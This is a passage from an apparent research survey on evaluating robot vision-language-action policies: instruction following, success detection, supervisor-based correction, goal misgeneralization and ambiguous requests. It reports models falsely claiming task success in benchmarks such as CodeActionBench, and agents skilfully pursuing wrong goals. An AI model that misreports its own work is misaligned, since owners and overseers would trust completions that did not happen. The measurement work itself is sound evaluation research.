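In target replacement on LIBERO, π0.5 moved well but went for the requested object in only 13.0% of trials. π0.5's predecessor, π0, usually approached the right object in INT-ACT but often failed to complete the task. The difference could come from the scoring, the training data or the objects in the scene.

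INT-ACT's scoring is generous. A robot can pass if its hand comes within 5 centimetres of the right object on the way to something else, and it can approach several objects in one trial and still pass. LIBERO-CF requires a touch, and ManipScope counts the first object that the robot moves.

The training data may matter too. Each LIBERO-Object scene has only one task, so a policy can ignore the instruction. If the BridgeV2 demonstrations show different tasks in similar settings, a policy trained on them would have needed to rely more on the instruction. This is plausible, given how much better π0.5 followed instructions after InstructMove training. But INT-ACT doesn't vary the number of tasks per training scene, so it can't confirm that this explains its results.

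The evidence is strongest for the third explanation, that INT-ACT's scenes seldom contain another object the policy is likely to reach for. The original SimplerEnv scenes contain only the object to pick up and its destination, so a policy can score well by approaching the obvious thing to grasp, whatever the instruction. In LIBERO, by contrast, the old target is still on the table, and policies touched the requested object far more often when LIBERO-CF removed the old target.

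INT-ACT found a similar result. When asked to put a carton of orange juice on a plate, the version of π0 with earlier robot training approached the carton in 87.5% of trials. In a variant of the task, an orange was nearby and the instruction also named something the robot should not take. The same policy then approached the carton in 3% of trials and moved a wrong object in 78%. SpatialVLA's rate of correct intentions fell from 100% to 8%, and Magma's fell from 100% to 46%.

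The training and the 5-centimetre rule were the same before and after, so neither can explain the drop. The instruction changed, but π0's correct intentions stayed at 100% in a carrot task with a similar "not". The shared word "orange" probably made the competing object a more likely choice. Ordinary clutter had a much smaller effect, and correct intentions stayed above 80% for both versions of π0 and for Magma.

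The two sets of results are therefore compatible. INT-ACT shows that these policies can often find and approach an object they then fail to handle. Its high scores don't show that the policies would choose that object over a familiar or similar-sounding alternative. To measure how much each explanation contributes, researchers could train one policy on scenes with a single task and another on scenes with several, then test both with and without a familiar competitor. Scoring every trial by both approach and touch would show how much the results depend on the measure used.

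### Giving the arm a certainly correct goal

The reverse of the Auriga experiment keeps the arm and replaces the decisions with goals that are certain to be right. Any remaining failures then come from execution or from the way the motor system uses those goals.

*Prospection* (2019) describes an early test of this kind with a simulated robot that moved blocks. One network turned an instruction into a series of subgoals, and others carried them out. When given correct subgoals from the test data, the robot picked up a block and put it in the right area in 88.1% of trials. It succeeded in 88.0% of trials with unambiguous instructions in a fixed format and in 84.0% with ordinary sentences written by people. Ordinary language lowered the success rate by about four points, while roughly 12% of trials failed even with correct subgoals. The task was simple and the request was hard to misread, so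 these results are weak evidence about present-day robots.

The test is harder to run on a VLA, which usually has no separate input for a goal and may not follow even a perfectly worded request. Removing the competing objects makes the right choice easier, but it also leaves the arm with less clutter to work around. Researchers can instead count only the trials in which the robot went for the right object, but those may be the trials with easier objects.

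In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) come closer by training the part of a VLA that produces movements to represent what each movement is for. During training, a vision-language model interprets the immediate purpose of a clip from a demonstration. The policy learns to reconstruct that interpretation from its normal inputs, then uses it to choose its actions. On SimplerEnv's four original tasks, this raised GR00T N1.7's success rate from 64.3% to 84.7%. Almost three quarters of the gain came from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 36.0% to 96.0%.

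Better object choice probably doesn't explain much of this, because the scenes contain so few objects to choose from. The policy may have lost track of what a movement was meant to achieve, which would look like clumsiness to an observer. The extra training could also have improved the movements directly, and the policy still has to infer the purpose itself. But the design would permit a true mirror test, in which an experimenter inserts the teacher's interpretation of a correct demonstration into the policy during a new trial of the same task and counts the failures that remain.

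## Checking whether the task is done

In most of the tests so far, the robot did not have to detect when it had finished. LIBERO's simulator ends a trial as soon as the finishing condition holds, so a policy that would have pulled the milk back out of the fridge a second later still scores a success. At home, nothing stops the robot automatically, so it has to detect that it has met the goal or work out which condition is still unmet. It also has to keep later steps from undoing earlier ones.

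### Comparing the robot's claim with the result

To test whether a robot knows when its task is done, experimenters give it a command for declaring success and compare its declaration with the benchmark's success condition. For example, if a robot tries 100 times to put the milk in the fridge and close the door, they make this comparison for each attempt.

| | Milk inside, door closed | Something still undone |
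|---|---|---|
| **Robot claims success** | 54 correct claims | 12 false claims |
| **Robot does not claim success** | 6 missed completions | 28 failures it does not claim as successes |

The success rate is 60%, but an owner who believed the robot's reports would think it had finished 66 times and would be wrong about 12 of them. The robot falsely claims success in 12 of its 40 failures (30%) and misses 6 of its 60 successes (10%), so it judges 70% of its failures and 90% of its successes correctly. Its balanced accuracy is the average of these last two figures, 80%. A robot that always claims success has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however often it succeeds.

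A robot that doesn't notice it has finished a task may keep working. Experimenters can count these needless actions by letting the trial continue after the success condition is first met. If the robot bumps the door open again in two of the six trials where it doesn't notice that it has finished, its success rate is 60% by LIBERO's rule but 58% when success is judged at the end of the trial.

If the robot falsely claims that the task is done, it may not have noticed that the door was ajar, or it may not have understood that closing the door was part of the task. Asking it to report on each condition separately would help to distinguish the two.

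*CodeActionBench* (2026) tests whether language models that control robots by writing code correctly report success. The models receive camera images, the robot's state and contact feedback, but not the benchmark's verdict. In 75 attempts per set-up, GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, while Claude Opus did so in 34.2% and 26.8% in two different harnesses. GPT-6 Astra also chose to end 72 of its attempts, compared with 63 and 54 for Claude Opus. If an attempt reaches a budget limit before the model gives a verdict, it is unknown what the model would have claimed, so such attempts should be counted separately.

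Missed completions can be very common. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the open model InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. Most of its actions after meeting the goal were commands to move somewhere else, so it had not simply run out of time. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only four completions. Some models also claimed success before making any progress. They may have misjudged the scene or used the report to quit, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two.

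### Where GPT-6 Astra's checks went wrong

The Joint Research Team's *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* examines videos and logs of trials that failed even with extra preparation and steps. It describes individual cases but doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurred.

In one RoboDojo task, GPT-6 Astra had to hang mugs on pegs. A mug's handle overlapped a peg in the head camera's image, and the model took this as evidence that the mug was hanging. It did not check that the peg passed through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. This is mainly a fault of perception, since a handle in front of a peg can look like a handle around it. The model seems to have had the right goal. A more accurate arm might have hung the mug on the first attempt, but it would not have improved the check.

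A second viewpoint might have helped. On a real two-armed robot, the same model moved its free arm until the camera on that wrist showed the mouth of a vase, then put a flower in the vase. So the model can look for better evidence, although it doesn't always do so.

The puzzle case is harder to classify. GPT-6 Astra reported that four jigsaw pieces formed the required rectangle, but it detected that the trial had not ended and kept adjusting them, which pulled the pieces apart. The model had the right target shape and detected that something was wrong, but it did not identify the problem. It may have failed to detect the remaining gaps, which would be a fault of perception, or it may have misjudged how small they had to be, which would be a fault in its understanding of the goal. The description doesn't settle which. Its movements were also at fault, because they widened the gaps they were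 meant to close. Without the hint that the trial was still running, the model might have stopped earlier, after wrongly reporting that the puzzle was complete.

In another case, GPT-6 Astra moved four eggs into a holder and reported that they were in place, but the benchmark scored the trial as a failure with partial credit. An egg may have sat slightly too high, or the benchmark may have had a requirement that the model was not given. One task in Bench2Dex, a benchmark for robot hands, has such a hidden requirement. The instruction asks for three condiments in a box, but the success check also requires two of the bottles to stand upright. A robot could follow that instruction exactly and still have its report of success counted as false.

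In one trial, GPT-6 Astra failed to preserve its earlier progress. It had put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand. It then went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headband off the stand, and ran out of steps before it could hang the headphones again. The immediate fault was in the movement. It is less clear whether the adjustment was needless. Under the team's rules, a trial ends once the benchmark verifies success, and this one was still running, so some condition was probably unmet. The earcup may have been the problem, or the model may have looked in the wrong place or tried for a neater result than the task required.

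The refrigerator case comes from the Joint Research Team's household prototype, where the clock keeps running while the model thinks. GPT-6 Astra opened the refrigerator to store milk, then started carrying fruit to the table, and the door stayed open from 300 to 765 seconds. It was shut by the end of the trial, so checking only the final state would not have revealed the problem. Since the door did get shut, difficulty with the movement is an unlikely cause. The model may have forgotten a door that was out of view, or it may not have regarded closing it promptly as part of the task. Or it may have planned to close the door after moving the fruit, and slow thinking turned a short delay into almost eight minutes. The team's interpretation is that the model lost track of the rest of the home. Asking the model about the door while it carried the fruit would test this.

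A benchmark has to check the whole trial to detect such lapses. The team proposes rules such as closing the refrigerator within a minute of opening it. Checking only for a desired state can also miss later damage. In BEHAVIOR-1K's bacon-cooking task, the condition "cooked" depends on the highest temperature the bacon has reached, so it remains true after the bacon burns.

### Automatic success detectors

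Someone has to judge whether a real robot has finished its task, because there is no simulator to check the finishing condition. Watching thousands of trials takes a lot of time, so researchers increasingly give the instruction and a recording to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The table gives balanced accuracy for four of the detectors. One source, BridgeDataV2-Fail, was made by altering recordings of successful demonstrations.

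| Detector | Average over sources | BridgeDataV2-Fail | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 79% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75% | 71% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 57% | 54% |
| Guardian | 63% | 85% | 53% |

No detector had a higher average than Gemini 3 Flash, and none exceeded 60% on assembly, where guessing gives 50%. The detectors did much better when an object's movement showed whether the task had succeeded. In assembly, the difference between a peg that is fully inserted and one that stops just short may occupy only a few dozen pixels. When the evidence was ambiguous, models tended to predict success, and more reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the decisive area raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

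Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained their detector, Guardian, on artificial failures, including altered recordings from the BridgeDataV2 robot dataset. It beat every other detector on BridgeDataV2-Fail, which they had created, but its average score was well below those of general-purpose models. They report that adding Guardian to a robot system raised task success, so an imperfect detector can still be useful on suitable tasks.

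GPT-6 Astra was not among the 13. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested it on recordings of the SO-101 arm, where it reached 93.3% balanced accuracy from four frames per trial. The paper's own open model, also called RoboJev, was trained on 52,598 recordings and reached 95.2% from ten frames and extra camera views, a difference within the margin of error. FailBench's best detector reached 78% on recordings from the same source, ArmnetBench. The selected recordings differ, but newer detectors are probably better when the outcome is reasonably visible.

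RoboJev's accuracy fell to 78.2% on 459 recordings from laboratories and robots that were not in its robot training. The model it started from scored 79.4% on the same recordings, so the robot training did not improve accuracy on them. RoboJev also gives a probability of success, and the average gap between that probability and the actual frequency of success grew from 3.2 to 14.8 percentage points. A researcher with a new robot would need to check a sample by hand before relying on its verdicts or probabilities.

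Some recordings don't contain enough evidence for anyone to tell whether the robot succeeded. A person labelling 200 community videos for Chen could not decide on 65 of them. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy was measured only on the other 135.

Another type of detector monitors the policy while it works. Navasardyan and colleagues describe several, including SAFE, which predicts failure from a VLA's internal activations, and FIPER, which looks for unfamiliar situations and uncertain plans. Most of these monitors set their alarm threshold using only successful trials. They should work well on robots that behave erratically, but they may miss a policy that smoothly delivers the usual ketchup to someone who asked for milk, because that movement resembles the successful trials. A detector that takes the instruction as input has a better chance of catching this error. RoboJev's training data includes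 recordings paired with the wrong instruction and labelled as failures. FailBench doesn't test whether detectors catch bad plans, so its scores are weak evidence of how well they catch misread goals.

### How detector errors change a score

Let s be the true success rate, a the share of successes that a detector recognises, and b the share of failures that it recognises. The measured success rate is then

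m = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

Suppose a detector correctly identifies 87% of successes and 67% of failures, so that its balanced accuracy is 77% and it is more likely to mistake a failure for a success than the reverse. A policy that succeeds in 20% of trials would then appear to succeed in 43.8%, and one that succeeds in 60% would appear to succeed in 65.4%. The weaker policy's measured success rate is more than double its true rate, and the gap between the two policies shrinks from 40 percentage points to 21.6.

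In general, the measured difference between two policies is the real difference multiplied by a + b − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 77%, this factor is 0.54. At 60%, the best result on contact-rich assembly, it is 0.20, so a real difference of 40 points would be measured as 8. More trials make the measured rate more precise but don't remove this distortion.

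Researchers can correct for it if they know a and b for the robot and tasks in question and if both policies produce equally recognisable failures. The second condition can easily fail. The detector will wrongly report success more often for a policy that leaves the peg just short of the hole than for one that drops it on the floor, so even the ranking of the policies could be wrong.

Detector errors can also enter the training data. If developers kept every trial that this detector accepted from the weaker policy, about 60% of the recordings would show failures. A policy trained on them would learn to stop short too.

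Scores from LIBERO and the simulated part of RoboDojo don't have this problem, because the simulator checks the conditions. The risk is greater where a detector replaces the simulator's check or a human judge. Navasardyan and colleagues cite the example of WorldGym, which tests policies in generated video. Its judge, GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 89% on one set of real recordings, compared with an average of 69% in FailBench.

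### RoboThink's two kinds of correction

If a detector finds a failure early enough, the robot can try to correct it, but the right correction depends on the cause. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (November 2026) built a system that sends the policy separate corrections for the goal and the movement. A vision-language model, by default Claude Opus 5.5, supervises the policy. It receives the user's request, recent camera frames and a table comparing the commanded movements with the actual ones. It checks the robot after each of the first three chunks of movement, then after every fourth chunk.

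If the robot has the wrong goal, the supervisor rewrites its instruction. If the hand keeps drifting to the left, the supervisor sends feedback such as "push right, slightly". Simply adding this feedback to the instruction lowered FastWAM's success rate under a random drift from 42% to 16%, because the policy reacted to the extra text but not to its meaning.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the part of the policy that produces movements to use the feedback. The training target was the planned movement minus the supervisor's estimate of the drift. They also trained the policy on the same situation with different feedback and a different target. Otherwise it could have learned the right movement from the situation alone, much as policies trained on one task per scene can ignore the instruction.

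A test with reworded requests shows that the two corrections address different faults. The table gives FastWAM's success rates after this training.

| | No drift | Constant drift | Random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 51% | 1% | 14% |
| Feedback on movement | 57% | 56% | 49% |
| Feedback on movement and rewritten instructions | 73% | 81% | 72% |

Feedback on movement recovers most of the successes lost to drift, but about half of the trials still fail. Rewriting unusual requests as plain commands then raises the success rate by 16 to 25 points. The movement feedback does not change the goal, so these extra successes must come mostly from better understanding of the request.

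With ordinary instructions, RoboThink raised success from 9% to 87% under a constant drift and from 42% to 84% under a random one. GPT-6 Astra controlling the arm alone scored 78% and 84%, but its successful trials took a median of 2.1 minutes, compared with 55 seconds for RoboThink. Without drift, RoboThink lowered success from 96% to 89%, partly because the supervisor sometimes gave false alarms. The supervisor's prompt described the possible fault, which makes the diagnosis easier than it would be on a robot with an unknown defect.

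### Correcting the goal halfway through

Correcting the instruction is often not enough once the robot has started the wrong task. Its training demonstrations began from ordinary starting positions, so its policy may fail to fetch the milk when the gripper is already around the butter. RoboThink therefore makes the robot undo its movement first. The robot opens its gripper, repeats its past commands in reverse order and in the opposite direction, and then follows the new instruction.

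Zhang and colleagues tested this with FastWAM and Cosmos Policy. In some trials, the robot received the wrong instruction and only the supervisor received the real request. In others, the user corrected the instruction after three chunks. Each cell gives the success rate without RoboThink, then with it.

| Situation | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task, known only to the supervisor | 0% / 96% | 0% / 100% |
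| Wrong object, known only to the supervisor | 53% / 98% | 44% / 98% |
| User corrects the task | 7% / 91% | 20% / 100% |
| User corrects the object | 71% / 100% | 47% / 100% |

The task corrections are the strongest evidence. They use LIBERO-Goal, where the policy needs the instruction. FastWAM received the correct instruction in both conditions, so the rise from 7% to 91% shows that it could do the task but usually couldn't do it from where it was.

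The object results are less convincing. Without RoboThink, FastWAM delivered the object the user wanted in 53% of trials, even though its instruction named a different one. In these LIBERO-Object trials, the user always wanted the scene's usual target, so the policy probably succeeded by ignoring the wrong instruction and fetching the usual object. The near-perfect scores with RoboThink therefore don't show that it could make the policy fetch an unusual object, which target replacement is meant to test.

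Success also depends on when the robot undoes its movements. When the robot had the wrong instruction and retraced its movements only after the supervisor reported that it was off task, FastWAM succeeded 56% of the time. Success rose to 96% when the robot also retraced its movements the first time the supervisor replaced an instruction that wasn't the user's request. But retracing after every rewrite undid useful work when the supervisor had only simplified the wording, and success with reworded requests and a constant drift fell from 81% to 59%.

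Reversing the arm's commands also doesn't reverse their effects. In the trials where the user corrected the robot, it had usually made only about 30 small movements, so there was little to undo. If it had already poured the milk into the wrong cup, retracing its path would move the arm back but leave the milk in that cup.

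## Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A skilled robot with a wrong goal will achieve it unless someone corrects the goal in time. AI researchers first demonstrated this failure, called goal misgeneralization, in simple video games, where they could move the goal and watch what a trained agent did. Target replacement doesn't show whether a robot that fetches ketchup when asked for milk is pursuing a wrong goal or only replaying a practised movement, and the video game experiments bear on that question.

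### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn by trying to earn a numerical reward. It defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible.

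In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) drop the requirement of a reward. They attribute a goal to a model if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not its network represents that goal. They also add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Provisionally, they count a model as capable if a better prompt or a little extra training would make it do the task well.

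One example from Shah and colleagues shows how pursuing the wrong goal differs from capability failure. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner around obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties.

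The two definitions can classify the same robot's behavior differently. In *LTM* (2026), a real robot had to move a requested number of objects, from one to four, out of a box. π0.5, which had no memory, succeeded in 11.25% of trials. It tended to keep picking until about as many objects were left as in the demonstrations. This looks like a robot competently pursuing the wrong goal, making the box look familiar instead of moving the requested number of objects. But a policy without memory can't keep count of what it has moved, so by Shah and colleagues' definition this is probably a capability failure. A version with memory succeeded in 82.5% of trials.

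Shah and colleagues' definition suits most robot policies better, because imitation learning doesn't use a reward and because it matters whether the robot could have done what the user asked. Its weak point is the phrase "a little extra training", since a few demonstrations might teach the robot a new skill instead of revealing one it already had.

### Coins and keys

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agent still ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

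The agent might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to move right. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels was enough to greatly reduce the problem.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a trial trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

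### Testing whether behaviour has a goal

Saying that an agent "wants" keys is only useful if some behaviour would count against it. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared two explanations of a path τ through a small grid. One treats the mover as an "agent" that heads for some goal, and the other as a "device" that follows fixed rules without a goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

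The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over possible devices d. η is the weight each goal or device gets before anyone sees the path. In the table, a lower number means the explanation fits better.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
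| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies the misdirected policy as goal-directed and the stuck one as not. But a policy that had memorised a single route would also score 0.9999 from its usual starting point, because it would take the same path as the misdirected policy, and only a change to the situation would reveal the difference. Langosco and colleagues add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so researchers testing robots have to change the scene and see whether the robot's behaviour adapts.

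### An early agent that took instructions

In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to follow short written instructions in Minecraft. They started with a network that had learned from 70,000 hours of gameplay video. They then picked later moments in recordings and trained the network as if the player had been trying to reach them.

Even so, the agent often ignored its instruction and did what it would have done without one. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this with the kind of guidance that *When Vision Overrides Language* later used on π0.5. This significantly improved performance, so the instruction had been influencing the agent, but too weakly. The agent was therefore capable of following instructions better than it did, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires, although an agent acting from habit isn't necessarily pursuing a particular wrong goal.

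### Why more of the same training does not help

Suppose a robot could learn either to fetch the object that the user names or to fetch whatever stands in the usual place. If the named object stands in the usual place in every demonstration, both rules predict the same movements. Each demonstration is equally likely under either rule, so after n of them

odds after training = odds before training × 1ⁿ

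The demonstrations can make the robot better at grasping, but they can't favour the intended rule. Which rule the network learns depends on which is easier to learn and partly on chance. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to often learn simple stand-ins for the goal instead.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested this with π0.5. After they increased the share of LIBERO's demonstrations used in training from 25% to 100%, the success rate on every test with swapped objects or changed tasks was still at least 34 points below the rate on the original tasks. On a real arm, they kept the number of demonstrations at 400 and varied what those demonstrations showed. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions after training on one layout, and in 30 after training on four layouts that required different movements under the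 same instruction. When they also trained on matching demonstrations together, it succeeded in 35. Like the few randomly placed coins, the varied layouts made the two rules predict different things.

A policy trained on robot recordings also has little need for the instruction once a movement is under way. *APT* (2026) points out that each recording has one instruction but many images and movements. According to *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026), the instruction becomes redundant as the movement unfolds. A hand halfway to the ketchup already shows where it is going, so a policy can learn to infer its goal from the position of its arm.

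*Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) reports that the policy DM0.5, given the same revised instruction, selected different objects depending on the arm's posture. When the request changed from alphabet soup to cream cheese partway through, the policy put the soup away before completing the new task.

### A wrong goal or a replayed movement

For the robot that fetches ketchup instead of milk, three explanations predict different responses to a change in the scene.

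| Change | Robot replays a movement | Robot seeks a place | Robot seeks the ketchup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the ketchup with another object | Closes its hand at the old place | Takes the other object | Follows the ketchup |
| Also shift that other object slightly | Misses it | Adjusts and takes it | Follows the ketchup |
| Block the usual path | Runs into the obstacle | Goes around | Goes around |

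Swapping the objects doesn't distinguish replaying a motion from pursuing a goal of reaching a place, so the small shift is essential. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the robot grasped at the empty spot, which is equally ambiguous.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in LIBERO-Object and recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper. Five closed it at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 trials and reached the moved object in 42. The instruction was the usual one, so the policies weren't reliably pursuing even the usual object once it had moved.

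When Zhang and colleagues changed the request but kept the scene the same, the policies failed in two ways. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always went to the location used in the scene's usual task, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 trials. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in the demonstrations for that object, even though it was now somewhere else. π0.5 did this in 157 of 200 trials.

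This complicates the target replacement results of Jiang and colleagues. Requested objects in LIBERO-Object have only two usual places, so the ketchup may now stand where the milk usually does. In such a trial, π0.5 could respond to the word "milk" by reaching for the milk's usual place, and so pick up the ketchup. Because the ketchup is the old object, π0.5 would look as if it had ignored the instruction, even though it had used the instruction to choose where to reach.

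Chen and colleagues swapped the requested object with another, then moved that other object by 10 centimetres. In all nine trials, π0.5 followed the wrong object to its new position and picked it up, which rules out a replay of fixed coordinates. Across 381 trials with various changes to the scene or instruction, people who watched the recordings classified 69% as familiar behaviour from the demonstrations and 27% as correct or nearly correct responses. The other 4% had no coherent pattern, so outright capability failures were rare.

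However, the policies can adjust only within a limited range. Zhang and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO-Goal by different distances, left their old places empty, and measured how often each policy reached the objects.

| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

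The two shorter ranges contain only four scenes each, but the decline is large. Zhang and colleagues suggest that vision refines the end of a movement without redirecting it. The same policy can therefore look goal-directed when an object moves a little but appear to replay a movement when the object moves a lot.

*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against pure replay. It changed scenes while ten policies were already moving. When a target block jumped to a new position, the hand turned towards it within a few steps, whether or not the trial later succeeded. The hand passed through the block's old position in only 27 of 150 failures. But the block moved just 6 or 12 centimetres, and π0.5 also adapted well to shifts of that size in LIBERO. Chen and colleagues also note that the same instruction requires different movements across CALVIN's demonstrations, so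 training on them encourages policies more strongly to respond to the scene.

Tests that block the robot's path have been less conclusive. *CALVIN-MAX* includes obstacles on the robot's route, but a success rate doesn't show whether the robot deliberately avoided an obstacle or happened to miss it. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which also changes scenes during a task, similarly notes that completing the task doesn't show that the policy detected the change or replanned.

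In LIBERO, π0.5 is best described as having the goal of picking up whatever is in a familiar place, and it pursues that goal flexibly over short distances. This makes it more like the agent that ran to the end of the level than like a recording.

### Whether the robot could have done the right thing

Shah and colleagues' definition counts π0.5's behaviour as goal misgeneralization only if the model was also capable of reaching the moved object. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking each of the two routes from the instruction to the arm. With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials, by a strict count. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route from the words to the action raised it to 64. The instruction was directing the arm towards the object through the image and towards the object's usual place through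 the direct route.

They then corrected the movement without any further training:

ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

Here v is the movement the policy would normally produce, v_g is the effect of the image route and v_d is the effect of the direct route. In LIBERO-Object scenes with swapped positions, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. The policy reached for the milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from 0. So in many of the earlier failures, the policy had the skill but did not use it.

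The same experiment revealed a risk in amplifying the whole instruction, as *When Vision Overrides Language* does, because this also strengthens the model's tendency to reach for the object's usual place. When the alphabet soup had moved, π0.5 reached it in 5 of 50 attempts with this method, down from 21 without it, and most of the other attempts landed on the butter that had taken the soup's place.

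A policy's memory can also give it the wrong goal. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes policies that received the stored history of a task with the opposite target. Each policy committed to that target in all 48 trials.

### When better motor skill makes matters worse

Let g be the chance that a robot misreads the goal and m the chance that it achieves whatever goal it pursues. It then completes the right task with probability (1 − g)m and a wrong one with probability gm. If g stays at 20% and training raises m from 50% to 90%, right completions rise from 40 to 72 in 100 trials, but wrong completions also rise, from 10 to 18. This robot completes more wrong tasks even though it misreads requests just as often as before, unlike robots A and B, which misread goals at different rates.

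Whether that is a bad trade depends on the stakes. If each right completion has a benefit B and each wrong one does harm H, the average value of a trial is

V = m[(1 − g)B − gH]

The skill m multiplies everything in the brackets, so more skill makes the robot more useful if the bracketed total is positive and more harmful if it is negative. With g at 20%, the total becomes negative when a wrong completion does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. Fetching the wrong drink does much less harm than that, but handing someone the wrong medicine could do far more. The formula leaves out the harm from dropped and broken objects, which better skill would reduce.

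Shah and colleagues' sphere agent lost reward by competently following the wrong partner. It would usually have earned 0 or 1 by standing still or moving at random.

Skill can also make errors harder to catch. A person watching a robot fumble with a bottle has a reason to look closely and time to see that it is the wrong bottle. Suppose people stop half of the wrong actions that a clumsy robot would otherwise complete, but only a tenth of those a fluent robot would. With the numbers above, wrong completions would rise from 5 to about 16 in 100 trials, more than threefold. If people stopped the same share for both robots, wrong completions would less than double. These detection rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would require an experiment with human supervisors.

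### Whether more capable systems misread less

The argument assumes that g stays fixed while m rises. If a more capable robot also understands requests better, completed wrong actions could fall. For that to happen in the example, g would have to drop from 20% to below about 11%, because 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11.

Some evidence supports this hope, since GPT-6 Astra chooses the requested object far more reliably than trained policies do. But its advantage is general knowledge, and it often moves worse than they do.

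A robot can perform well on familiar tasks and still misread a changed request. Of the six VLAs that Zhang and colleagues compared, TurboVLA had the highest average on the original LIBERO tasks, at 97.7%, and π0-FAST the lowest, at 85.5%. When the request changed, TurboVLA reached the right object in only 17.3% of trials, compared with 42.6% for π0-FAST. The six models differ in much besides skill, so these results don't show that skill causes misreading. However, *From Intention to Execution* found that training a vision-language model on movements can erode its reasoning ability.

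Training that targets the misreading does better, but only for the distinctions it covers. After Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on varied scenes, they asked it to put a bowl in a new place. It put the bowl in the old place in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for the original policy. When they named a different object, it still picked up the bowl. Every instruction in that part of its training had named the same bowl, so it could complete those tasks without using the object's name.

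## Instructions that are ambiguous, impossible or dangerous

In nearly all the tests so far, the right response to an instruction was to carry it out. But people also ask for "the milk" when there are two kinds, for milk that has run out, or for something that would hurt somebody. The robot should then ask which kind is meant, report the problem or decline. Chen and colleagues note in their position paper that current benchmarks leave out impossible and dangerous requests.

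Semantic and motor reliability don't measure whether a robot can recognize when it shouldn't carry out an instruction as given. A robot that neatly puts a knife in a toy box on request is reliable in both senses, because it pursued the goal in the instruction and achieved it. Tests need a separate score for whether it should have gone ahead.

| Request | Example | Right response | Matched request that the robot should carry out |
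|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Bring the milk", with two kinds in the fridge | Ask which one | The same words, with one kind in the fridge |
| Impossible | "Bring the milk", with none in the house | Report that there is none | The same words, with milk in the fridge |
| Dangerous | Put the knife in the toy box | Decline and explain why | Put the wooden spoon in the toy box |

The last column is necessary because a robot that refused everything would handle every dangerous request correctly. Experimenters therefore need to measure both how often the robot stops when it should and how often it stops when it shouldn't.

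### Deciding when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) presents a method for deciding when a request is ambiguous enough to justify a question. In one example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. These probabilities are often overconfident, so a cutoff chosen by hand would have no clear meaning. Ren and colleagues instead set the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers.

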